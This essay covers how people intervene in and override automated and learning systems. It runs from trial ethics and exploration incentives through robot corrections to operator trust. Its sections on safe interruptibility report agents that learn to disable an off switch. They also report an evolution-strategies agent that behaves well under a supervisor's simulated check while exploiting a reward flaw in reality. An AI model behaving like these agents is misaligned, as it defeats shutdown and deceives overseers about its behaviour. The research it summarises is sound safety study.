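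The main objection is that those participants volunteered. The Belmont Report, which has guided US research ethics since 1979, requires that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. As *Worse Than Spam* (2017) summarises it, the report also asks researchers to minimise possible harms and distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly. An emergency patient whose ambulance takes an untested route has not consented to the test. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) makes a similar complaint about companies that test self-driving cars on public roads, because everyone the cars meet becomes part of the experiment. It proposes that the companies publish their data, partly as an imperfect substitute for consent. This would spread the benefits more widely but do little for an injured pedestrian.

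Researchers also often justify medical trials by experts' uncertainty about which treatment is better. A trial is harder to defend on this ground if the new treatment is expected to work 50% of the time and the existing one works 60% of the time. If the existing treatment also worked 50% of the time, then on average the first patient would give up nothing and each later patient would gain 1/12 of a success. A system that only ran trials between options that looked equally good would learn less, but it would not knowingly give anyone the option that looked worse.

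In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues are especially concerned about systems that experiment autonomously in transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that social media and AI companies constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine has. Without such checks, a trial's only ethical review may be a dispatcher deciding within a few seconds whether to veto it.

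### Getting people to explore when others benefit

People who choose for themselves may refuse to explore even when exploring would benefit everyone overall. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, studied people who arrive one at a time, choose once and care only about their own result. A planner sees every result and can recommend choices but not order them. The navigation app Waze is in roughly this position. Its co-founder admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route, and the driver's trip then provides some.

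Publishing every result does not ensure that people try every option. In one example, the first option's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, averaging 2, and the second's is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, averaging 0. Each payoff is fixed, so one try reveals it. The first person picks the first option because its average is higher. If the planner announces the result, the next person tries the second option only if the first option paid less than 0. There is a one-in-six chance of that, and otherwise nobody ever tries the second option.

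The planner can double that chance by revealing less. Suppose she recommends the second option whenever the first paid 1 or less, without saying how much it paid. The person who gets this recommendation knows only that the first option pays between −1 and 1. That averages 0, the same as the second option, so he has no reason to refuse. People further back in the queue have more reason to comply, because the recommendation may mean that someone has already tried the second option and found it better. The planner can mix new trials in with recommendations based on such findings.

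Kremer and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a limited number of people, however long the queue is. As the queue grows, the average loss compared with a planner who could give orders shrinks towards zero. The planner should explore less when fewer people are left to benefit.

Someone who doesn't know their place in the queue has no conflict with the planner. In the treatment example, a patient equally likely to be any of the 100 expects to gain 0.032 successes from a policy that tries the new treatment once. Only a patient who knows she is first has a reason to object. This is perhaps the best argument that a trial can be fair to the person who loses by it, but it holds only if people could have accepted the policy before learning their place.

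The theory requires users to understand the planner's policy and calculate what a recommendation implies. Slivkins notes that real people may dislike being singled out for exploration or refuse advice that comes without evidence. Users may also know things the planner does not. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give the example of drivers who hear a traffic report on the radio and ignore the app's suggestion. They also describe a case in which each person has a 50% chance of privately seeing all earlier results. In that case, no policy of recommendations that people would reliably follow produces enough exploration, though other kinds of message still work. In some other cases, nothing works.

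A dispatcher resembles one of these short-lived decision-makers because she is responsible for tonight's late arrivals, while later shifts benefit from tonight's trial. Hiding which trips were trials would make her less likely to veto them, but it would stop her from catching a trial that the software had assigned to a patient in cardiac arrest. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Belmont Report's requirement of adequate information.

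Incentives are a more open approach. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a planner with money to spend should use all of it to persuade the second person to explore. An ambulance service could do something similar without paying anyone. It could agree in advance which trials are acceptable and not count the delays they cause against the dispatcher who allows them.

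## How do interruptions change what a machine learns?

When a person overrides a trial, the software records what happened after the person stepped in instead of the result its own choice would have produced. A learning system may then learn from the interruption itself and, for example, rate a good option as a poor one. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of its options.

Many of the systems in this research use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes its policy for choosing actions to get more reward. The software often estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward it can expect after taking that action in a given situation. These estimates let it credit an early action for a later reward. For example, going through a door brings no reward itself, but it is worth doing if there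 is a rewarded task on the other side.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. The outside work matters more, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 6 for sorting inside, 10 for finishing the outside job, and 0 for a run that the person stops.

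At the door, the robot chooses between sorting and going out. Going out earns nothing immediately. Once outside, the robot either carries a box, which earns 10, or stops, which earns 0. After each step, the software revises the value of the action it has just taken:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward + value of the next action − old value)

Here *α* is the fraction of each error that the software corrects, much like *g* in the funnel calculation. Most systems also discount later rewards slightly, but this example uses no discount.

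Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ in which next action they use to estimate value. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next. Outside, the robot carries a box half the time and stops the other half, so the value of going outside settles around 5. Sorting is worth 6, so the robot learns to stay inside. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, even when the robot is forced to stop. The best action outside is carrying a box, so going outside keeps its value of 10 and the robot keeps choosing it.

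The change can happen quickly. If Sarsa starts with a value of 10 and corrects a tenth of each error, five stops in a row bring the value down to 5.9. The robot then goes outside only when it explores, so it may take a long time to learn that the weather has improved.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They also showed how to fix Sarsa, and they call the fixed version Safe Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, the update ignores the forced action and uses one drawn from the robot's own policy. Under that policy, the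 robot would carry a box once outside, so going outside keeps its value of 10.

Because the Q-learning robot ignores the interruptions when it learns, it averages 5 per run while the rain continues, although it could earn 6 by staying inside. In return, it does the more important job whenever the weather allows. It also has no reason to avoid the person who stops it, which was Orseau and Armstrong's main concern. If being stopped lowers a robot's reward, it may learn to disable the stop button. But if it always rained at the warehouse and carrying the robot indoors were a nuisance, the owner might prefer a robot that learned to stay inside.

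### When the guarantee holds

The result depends on how the software records an interruption. Q-learning keeps the value of carrying a box at 10 only if the software records that the robot stopped. If it records that the robot carried a box and earned nothing, that value falls to 5, and the value of going outside falls with it. The same algorithm on the same robot could therefore produce opposite behaviour if two engineers logged interruptions differently.

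The robot also has to keep exploring, so in Orseau and Armstrong's proof the stop button cannot work every time while the robot is learning. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the chance that a press takes effect at 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* counts the robot's visits to that situation and *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, a press fails one time in ten at the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but gives the robot fewer chances to learn. A factory could hardly accept an emergency stop that sometimes fails. Once the robot has finished learning and its policy is fixed, the button can work every time.

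The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so they don't cover accidents that nobody can undo. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers could easily modify every algorithm in this way, including those that search directly for a good policy. They also pointed out that a robot should learn from some interruptions. If a person shuts it down every night at two o'clock, it should learn to finish or secure its work beforehand.

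*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on which next action it uses in its update. Earlier researchers had attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to Sarsa being on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following, and Q-learning being off-policy, meaning it can learn about a different one. But Safe Sarsa is also on-policy, and it ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does.

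Researchers tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop a robot on its way to a goal unless the robot first disables an off switch. In the other, the robot can cross a square containing whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of the robot's later moves random.

| Algorithm | What it uses to judge an action | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
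|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | A next action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | The next action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of a whole policy | Yes | No |

No algorithm both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky, which makes the robot move at random. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores damage that makes its actions unreliable. The designer can get both behaviors by recording interruptions and drunkenness differently. If the log shows the move the drunken robot chose rather than the random one it made, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

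Another of their experiments used a flawed reward. The software earned 0 for doing a task in a simulation and 2 for doing it in reality, and it could earn 1 more in either place by exploiting the flaw. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor ran the software's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the software received a reward of −3.

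Q-learning and Safe Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw, and had their work aborted every time. Ordinary Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation and exploiting the flaw there, for a reward of 1. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those with the highest reward, found a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for a reward of 3. Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms with the lowest reward may be the best to have, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

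### Teaching a machine what to avoid

Rain doesn't show that the robot was wrong to go outside. But if a person grabs the wheel because a self-driving car is about to hit a pedestrian, the person is correcting what the car was doing, and the car should learn from it.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a way to teach this lesson in three Atari games. A person watched every frame and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. The game received a safe action instead, and the software received a penalty. The catastrophes were entering the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

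The person did this for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down. The researchers then trained a second program, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to catch as many catastrophes as possible, which meant it also blocked some harmless actions. The blocker then took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

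Without oversight, the software caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed. In this game, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and score more points than on the harder second level. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the software learned instead to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The blocker's training data probably contained few examples like this. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train it, and the new blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

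The penalty alone did not make the software safe. In a comparison, the researchers stopped blocking after the first phase but kept the penalty, and the software still caused occasional catastrophes. In Pong, this seems to have happened mainly because the software forgot. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it rarely went there, and further learning gradually overwrote what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action when one was possible varied between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers switched off both learning and randomness, it attempted no catastrophes. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a learning system that has stopped making a mistake will never make it again.

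Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the method needs by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The time was short because the untrained software kept attempting catastrophes. As a system improves, it attempts fewer of them, so each useful correction takes more human attention. Software that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, the estimate was at least a year.

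These games were simple, and a person could prevent the catastrophes at the last moment. A supervisor, or a program that imitated one, would need much more skill to recognise a mistake hundreds of steps before it does harm.

### Corrections on real robots

Later researchers used interventions to teach robots how to do a task as well as what to avoid. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learned tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling a shelf and fitting a belt over pulleys.

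A person first demonstrates a task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises while the person watches, holding a device that can steer the arm. The person can take over at any moment, make a correction and hand control back. A separate program judges from camera images whether the task has succeeded. The robot receives a reward only when it succeeds, and some tasks add a small penalty for needless gripper movements.

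HIL-SERL gives corrections extra weight by storing them twice. One store holds everything that happens during practice, another holds the demonstrations, and corrections go into both. Each round of learning draws half its examples from each store. If the practice store holds 20,000 steps and the demonstration store holds 2,000, a corrected step is 11 times as likely to be drawn as one that the robot took by itself.

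| Task | Success when the robot only imitates people | Success with HIL-SERL | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 1.25 hours |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 hours |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 2 hours |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 6 hours |
| Average over all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | – |

The robots also finished in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the imitators. The imitators learned from the same amount of human data, so the improvement did not come from extra examples. But the comparison does not separate the benefit of human corrections from that of trial and error. When learning to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, the robot received demonstrations but no corrections, and its success rate still rose from 8% to 100%. Luo and colleagues report that corrections were crucial for the tasks that are hardest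 to learn from scratch.

People corrected the robots often at first and less as the robots improved, partly because the operators deliberately reduced their corrections as success rates rose. A falling number of corrections could also mean that the operator had become bored or had started to trust the robot too much, so the test of whether the robot has learned is its success rate without human help.

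The researchers also observed that robots improved faster when the operator corrected specific mistakes and otherwise let them explore. They report this from experience rather than a controlled test, but it fits their other results. If the operator had corrected every departure from the demonstration, the robot would have had few chances to find a faster method.

### Who gets the credit for a rescue?

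A person's correction can also teach a robot the wrong thing. Suppose a robot grips a connector badly, and a person takes over, regrips it properly and plugs it in. The robot receives its reward because the task succeeded. If the software credits every action in the sequence, it also credits the bad grip.

Suppose the robot succeeds 10% of the time after a bad grip and 80% after a good one, and a person can rescue 90% of the runs that would otherwise fail. If the person tries to rescue every failing run, the success rates become 91% and 98%. The difference between the grips shrinks from 70 percentage points to 7, so the robot will learn much more slowly which grip is better.

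If a person rescues some kinds of attempts more often than others, the software can learn to prefer the worse option. A bad grip is easy to see, so the person steps in. When a good grip fails, it usually fails later, perhaps because the connector catches on the edge of the socket, and the person might notice too late. If the person rescues only the bad grips, the bad grips appear to succeed 91% of the time and the good ones 80%, so the software would learn to prefer the bad grip.

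A designer could count every intervention as a failure, much as Saunders and colleagues did with their penalty. The bad grip's measured success rate would then stay at its true value of 10%, as long as people stepped in only when the robot was about to fail. But a nervous operator might also interrupt runs that would have succeeded. If the operator takes over in nine out of ten runs with a good but unusual grip, the grip's apparent success rate falls from 80% to 8%, and the robot learns to avoid it.

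Crediting the robot's actions separately from the person's is more accurate. The person's grip gets credit for the success that followed, while the robot's grip is valued by how well the robot would have done on its own from the situation it led to. HIL-SERL comes close to this because its update draws the next action from the robot's current policy, even where a person was steering. It resembles Safe Sarsa in this respect, but the proofs for Safe Sarsa do not apply to it. They assume a table with a separate entry for every situation and action, whereas HIL-SERL uses a neural network to estimate values from camera images.

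Rescues can still make the software overestimate values. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the estimates, especially early in training, and can destabilise learning. One likely reason is that the network generalises from data with many successes that begin from a badly held connector and few cases in which the robot was left to fail from there. Estimating what the robot would achieve alone requires some runs in which nobody helps. An operator can provide these by letting harmless failures happen, for the same reason that a manager might let through some trials she would like to veto.

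A rescue can also teach the robot to recover from a bad grip by releasing the connector and trying again. A bad grip then becomes less serious, but the robot should still prefer a good one because recovery takes time. With a discount of 3% per step, a recovery that takes 30 extra steps reduces the value of success to about 40% of what it would have been. The software makes a mistake only if it values the bad grip as though the robot could already recover when only the person can.

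The program that judges whether a robot succeeded can make mistakes too. In their survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that an automated check of a grasp may miss something it cannot sense. Learning can then reinforce the error, and the robot will repeat it.

### Different action or worse outcome?

What a robot learns from corrections also depends on what prompts them. A person could step in whenever the robot does something an expert would not do, or only when the robot's action is likely to end badly. The two rules often lead a person to step in at different times.

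A disagreement rule might trigger an intervention when the robot's hand is more than 10 millimetres from where an expert would put it. An outcome rule might trigger one when the expert's chance of success is more than 10 percentage points higher than the robot's.

| Situation | Robot's chance of success | Expert's chance of success | Disagreement rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot grips the part from the opposite side | 88% | 90% | Steps in | Waits |
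| The robot is 2 millimetres off line at a tight socket | 20% | 90% | Waits | Steps in |
| The robot and the expert both push towards a blocked socket | 5% | 5% | Waits | Waits |

The disagreement rule needs only an expert who knows what to do next. It suits the start of training, when most of the robot's departures from expert behaviour are mistakes. Later, it will also interrupt different methods that are as good as the expert's or better. A robot that learned only from such corrections would tend towards the expert's way of doing the task, including its faults.

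The outcome rule allows unfamiliar methods, but it requires a prediction of the outcome. If software makes that prediction, earlier rescues may have made it inaccurate. In the connector example, software that had counted the person's rescues as the robot's successes would give a bad grip a 91% chance of success and would not request help, although the robot alone would succeed only 10% of the time. Neither rule helps when the expert is also wrong.

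Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, proposed training in stages. A person first demonstrates a task, then intervenes while the system tries it, then only evaluates the results, and finally leaves the system to learn alone. They suggested moving to the next stage when the system's actions have a higher expected return than the person's. This comparison would determine how closely a person supervises during a whole period of training, rather than whether to step in at a particular moment. They did not test this criterion, and they also suggested simpler ones, such as reaching a set level of performance.

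Newer systems can ask for help themselves. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reviews several, including one that requests human assistance based on how uncertain the robot's policy is. Uncertainty differs from both disagreement and a poor expected outcome. A robot that is unsure which of two good grips to use doesn't need help, and one that is confidently wrong won't ask for it. Researchers increasingly try to economise on human attention. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, compares four methods on five real-robot tasks and measures how much people intervene as well as how often the robot succeeds alone.

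### What can an override teach?

In the cases so far, the designer knew why a person stepped in. Outside the laboratory, software usually records only that someone rejected its choice. The person might have had better information, been following a local rule, or been avoiding something difficult.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for medical software to learn from such rejections. Doctors and nurses overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts in the studies covered by one review. Many hospitals treat frequent overrides as a sign that the alerts are poor or that staff are tired of them. The paper argues that an override is also useful training data, because an expert has looked at a real patient and preferred something else. It distinguishes five reasons for an override, and each calls for a different change. The last column of the table applies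 these reasons to the ambulance dispatcher.

| Reason for the override | What the software should update | The dispatcher's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something about the patient that the software does not | The information it uses | She can see that a road has closed |
| The clinician has the same facts but judges them differently | Its estimate of how good the recommendation is | She thinks a six-minute delay is too long for this patient |
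| The clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff | Nothing | She has no time to brief the suggested crew |
| An institution's rule takes priority | Its record of local rules | The service requires the nearest crew for a cardiac arrest |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice | Its estimate of the clinician's ability | She has never used the new bridge and avoids it |

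Software can learn more from a small change to its recommendation than from a flat rejection. If a clinician accepts the recommended drug but halves the dose, the change indicates that the recommendation was nearly right and that the dose should be lower.

Singh and colleagues are most concerned about overrides that reflect a lack of skill. Their main example is a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend but some clinicians have never prescribed on their own. If 35 out of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a specialist for this reason, software that only counts their choices will count the referrals as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, a term also used for an unrelated bias in wildfire research.

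Their remedy is to give more weight to capable clinicians. Each clinician has an ability score, *k*, from 0 to 1 in each area of medicine, and their choices have weight *b*₀ + *b*₁*k*. Suppose the 35 who refuse the drug score 0.2 and the 15 who accept it score 0.9. As a rough weighted vote, with *b*₀ = 0.1 and *b*₁ = 1, the refusals count for 10.5 and the acceptances for 15, so the software keeps recommending the drug. If *b*₀ is 0.5 instead, the totals are 24.5 and 21, and the software stops recommending it. In this example, the remedy works only if *b*₀ is less than about a third of *b*₁.

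Clinicians do not label their overrides, so the software also has to infer the ability scores and the reasons. It estimates a clinician's ability partly from how well its own model of good treatment predicts that clinician's choices. This is circular, so an excellent doctor who keeps rejecting bad advice could look incompetent. Singh and colleagues therefore propose checking the trained model against patient outcomes in cases they had set aside. A simple comparison of outcomes could still mislead, because patients whose doctors overrode the software may have been sicker to begin with.

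Singh and colleagues name other ways the scheme could fail. Capable clinicians may share a bad habit, and giving them more weight would spread it. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought looks the same as one who agrees with them. And once the software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so there may never be data to show that stopping was a mistake. The researchers suggest occasionally presenting recommendations that the model rates poorly, which amounts to a trial.

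The scheme is a proposal that people affiliated with a group called Altitude developed while working on a live deployment. They have not yet reported tests of its predictions. An organisation could adopt the simplest part without any of the mathematics by asking people to pick a reason when they override the software. Some will pick whichever is quickest, but even a rough answer would help stop the software from lowering its confidence in its own decisions when someone overrides it because a road is closed.

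### Edits that restart learning

A person can also interrupt a machine's learning by changing its settings, without overriding individual decisions. In automated advertising, for example, the advertiser chooses a goal and a budget, and the provider's software decides when to show the ads, to whom, and how much to bid. Providers warn that large edits to a campaign can restart its learning.

Some edits to an ad campaign would plausibly make the software's old estimates a poor guide. Changing the goal from clicks to purchases, for example, changes the reward, and an audience that clicks readily may buy very little. A slightly larger daily budget, however, would leave most of what the software had learned intact.

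An edit may be worthwhile even if it restarts learning. Suppose each of a campaign's first 50 sales costs £30 in advertising while the software learns, and each later sale costs £20. Restarting learning then costs an extra £500. An edit that lowers the later cost to £18 recovers the £500 after 250 further sales. But an advertiser who makes a large edit every 50 sales will pay £30 for every sale.

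Providers have a commercial interest in advising customers to leave a campaign alone, because they earn money while its ads run, even if it is doing badly. They also control the software and decide when to describe it as learning, so customers can't easily check the claim. An advertiser with many similar campaigns could test the advice by making the edit in a random half of them and comparing the cost per sale over the following months, including sales made during relearning.

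## Why do people step in too early or too late?

An advertiser who keeps editing a campaign steps in too early, while the supervisors at the Hoogovens steelworks often stepped in too late and let faults escalate. Neither could see much of what the automation was doing, but people looking at the same display also differ in when they act. Around 1990, psychologists used a simulated dairy to study why.

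### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

Experiments by Moray, Hiskes and colleagues in *Trust and Human Intervention in Automated Systems* suggested that whether people intervene depends on their trust that the automation works and their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand. The researchers noted that many writers had claimed people and computers worked better together than apart, but few had modelled what makes a person intervene.

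Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulated milk pasteurisation plant from Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments in order to repeat them. Raw milk flows from a main vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes on to the output vat, colder milk returns for another pass, and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator controls the heating by hand and can either set the pump rate or leave it to an automatic controller. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, which shuts the plant down.

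Lee introduced faults into the pump and its display separately. The pump could run exactly at its target rate, always 10% above it, or randomly around it. The display could show the true rate, a rate 10% too high, or a rate with random error. These combinations made nine versions of the plant, and each operator ran each version four times.

Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Trust can therefore delay an intervention by making operators slower to notice a fault and more reluctant to take over after noticing it. *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control* reports that people who monitored the plant differently in normal operation also differed in how well they dealt with faults.

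Trust alone doesn't determine whether operators step in, since they may distrust a controller and still expect to do worse by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) tracked people's trust in three automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A time-series model using trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. However, part of the model's fit comes from the personal leanings, which a manager would not know for a new operator.

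Operators can wrongly take over or hold back because they misjudge either the controller or themselves. Suppose an operator thinks a pump's controller makes the right choice 80% of the time and that she does so 85% of the time, so she takes over. If the true figures are 90% for the controller and 75% for her, she will make two and a half times as many errors as it would have. Correcting either belief would have stopped her. Another operator is right 90% of the time but thinks he is right only 75% of the time. He will leave the pump to a controller that is right 80% of the time, although he should take over.

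People can also be slow to hand control back, so an intervention that began at the right time can still do harm by lasting too long. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) found that operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual control led to a catastrophic failure. Switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching does not explain this.

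The 2020 experiment supports the link between trust and intervention, but less strongly. When operators trusted the pump more, they made fewer manual changes (a correlation of −0.48) and spent more time in automatic mode (0.31). Trust accounted for about 23% of the variation in manual changes and 10% of the variation in time in automatic mode. These figures come from 324 runs by only nine people, after the researcher excluded three others whose plants had shut down. Runs by the same person tend to be alike, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 324 independent observations.

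The operators' habits varied more than the faults did. Three operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic mode. On average, the pump was in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in Muir and Moray's study. Lee suggests this may be because people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, or because the participants found manual control difficult and lacked confidence in it. The participants were all male students at a Japanese university, so culture could also play a part.

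Average trust in the nine plants ranged only from 73 to 85 on a 100-point scale. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish calibration (how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do) from resolution (how much that trust changes when the automation gets better or worse). Someone with poor resolution trusts a good controller and a bad one about equally. But in the dairy, a mild reaction may have been reasonable. The faults were small, and they affected how the pump responded to its target, so setting the target by hand would probably not have removed them.

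Knowing how the automation works may matter more outside the laboratory. *Understanding is key*, a study of rail signalling, found that understanding was the strongest component of people's trust. Laboratory studies had consistently pointed to reliability and competence instead. A signaller who understands why the software is holding a train can tell a sensible delay from a fault, which the Hoogovens supervisors often could not do.

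### Overrides on the factory floor

Managers may not know how often their staff intervene. *Unscheduled Manual Interventions in Automated Process-Control* (Hockey and Maule, 1995) describes a recently automated plant where operators sometimes took over the production schedule from the computer. Senior managers said in interviews that this was rare and happened only under close supervision. A questionnaire and a week of process records showed that it was much more common and added heavily to the operators' workload.

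Operators' strongest motives for overriding the automation were to make production faster and to improve its quality. The researchers had expected to find that operators were trying to regain personal control in a workplace dominated by automation, but they rejected that explanation after analysing the operators' reasons. Most operators thought the overrides were within their discretion, while managers regarded them as prohibited.

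People may prefer to give a respectable reason for breaking a rule, so the questionnaire cannot rule out that they wanted control. Even if they did want to improve production, that doesn't show that their overrides improved it, and in the evidence on vehicle planning and retail, the results of overrides vary from case to case. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connects this with how much people value their skill, and with how dull and responsible a job becomes when all they do is watch.

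Overrides that managers don't know about hide the schedule's faults from them, whatever the motive. Dispatchers would hide faults in the same way if they quietly fixed bad assignments.

### After seeing a mistake

People can also reject good automation because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting how well business students had done from their applications. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some how the person had performed, some both, and some neither. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

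Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable. Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that a controller is good (wrong in 10% of cases) and a 20% chance that it is bad (wrong in 30%). After one error, the chance that it is bad rises to 43%, and after five correct decisions in a row it falls back below 20%. The participants' mistake was to judge the model more harshly than the person, whose errors were larger.

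The example also suggests why the aversion might last. An operator who takes over after the first error never sees the five correct decisions that would restore her trust. She is in the same position as the depot manager who keeps vetoing evening deliveries. While she is in control, the software could keep showing what it would have done, so that she can compare its choices with her own.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) reports later experiments in which the same three researchers let some people adjust a model's forecasts. People were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts even slightly, and allowing larger changes made little difference to their willingness. A designer could therefore allow small adjustments so that people don't reject the software altogether. The adjustments would probably add some error, as demand planners' small changes did,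 but less than ignoring a better forecast would.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency in people who had not just watched an algorithm make mistakes. Participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience relied on the algorithm less than other people, and their accuracy suffered.

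Together, these experiments suggest that people become wary of algorithms after seeing them make errors, or when they have a judgement of their own to defend, rather than disliking algorithms in general. Both reasons usually apply to a supervisor. But the participants were only choosing between forecasts, while a supervisor who dislikes the software's decision also has to judge whether she can take over a process already under way in time.

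### Why a stopped car is hard to leave alone

When an automated car stops, the person supervising it has to decide whether it is waiting or stuck. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to supervise simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute runs. They watched recorded video from every car on one large screen. They could not drive the cars, but they could assign a car that needed help to a separate remote driver.

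A timer beside each video showed how long the car had been stationary, and a message next to it gave the reason for the stop. A coloured border showed the car's assessment. Participants learned that green meant the car was moving, amber meant a stop that was probably temporary, and red meant the car could not determine whether it would be able to move. The border usually turned amber after ten seconds.

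In each run, the researchers withheld the amber border from one car's final stop. They expected people to overlook more cars that needed help, but people called for help more often, both for cars that appeared stuck and for cars that should have been left alone. The effect sizes (each test statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants) were about 0.58 for the first group of cars and 0.65 for the second, and values above 0.5 are conventionally considered large.

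Bogg and Birrell attribute the result to a bias towards action and the tension people feel when something remains unfinished. On this view, the amber border reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. The colour code suggests a simpler explanation. Without the alert, the border did not change when the car stopped, so participants could reasonably suspect a fault, since the software apparently still classed the car as moving. A fairer test of reassurance would compare people who had learned to expect the amber border with people who had never seen one. The missing alert also always came at the end of a run, when people may have been more tired or impatient.

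The experiment did not test the timer, which was on the screen throughout. Participants said it was useful, but it may have prompted some of the interventions it was supposed to prevent. The longer a stop lasted, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). Over half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, during stops that averaged 45 seconds. One participant said that as time passed without further news, the stop began to look like a malfunction. Some participants suggested adding video from inside the car or updates on the passengers' progress.

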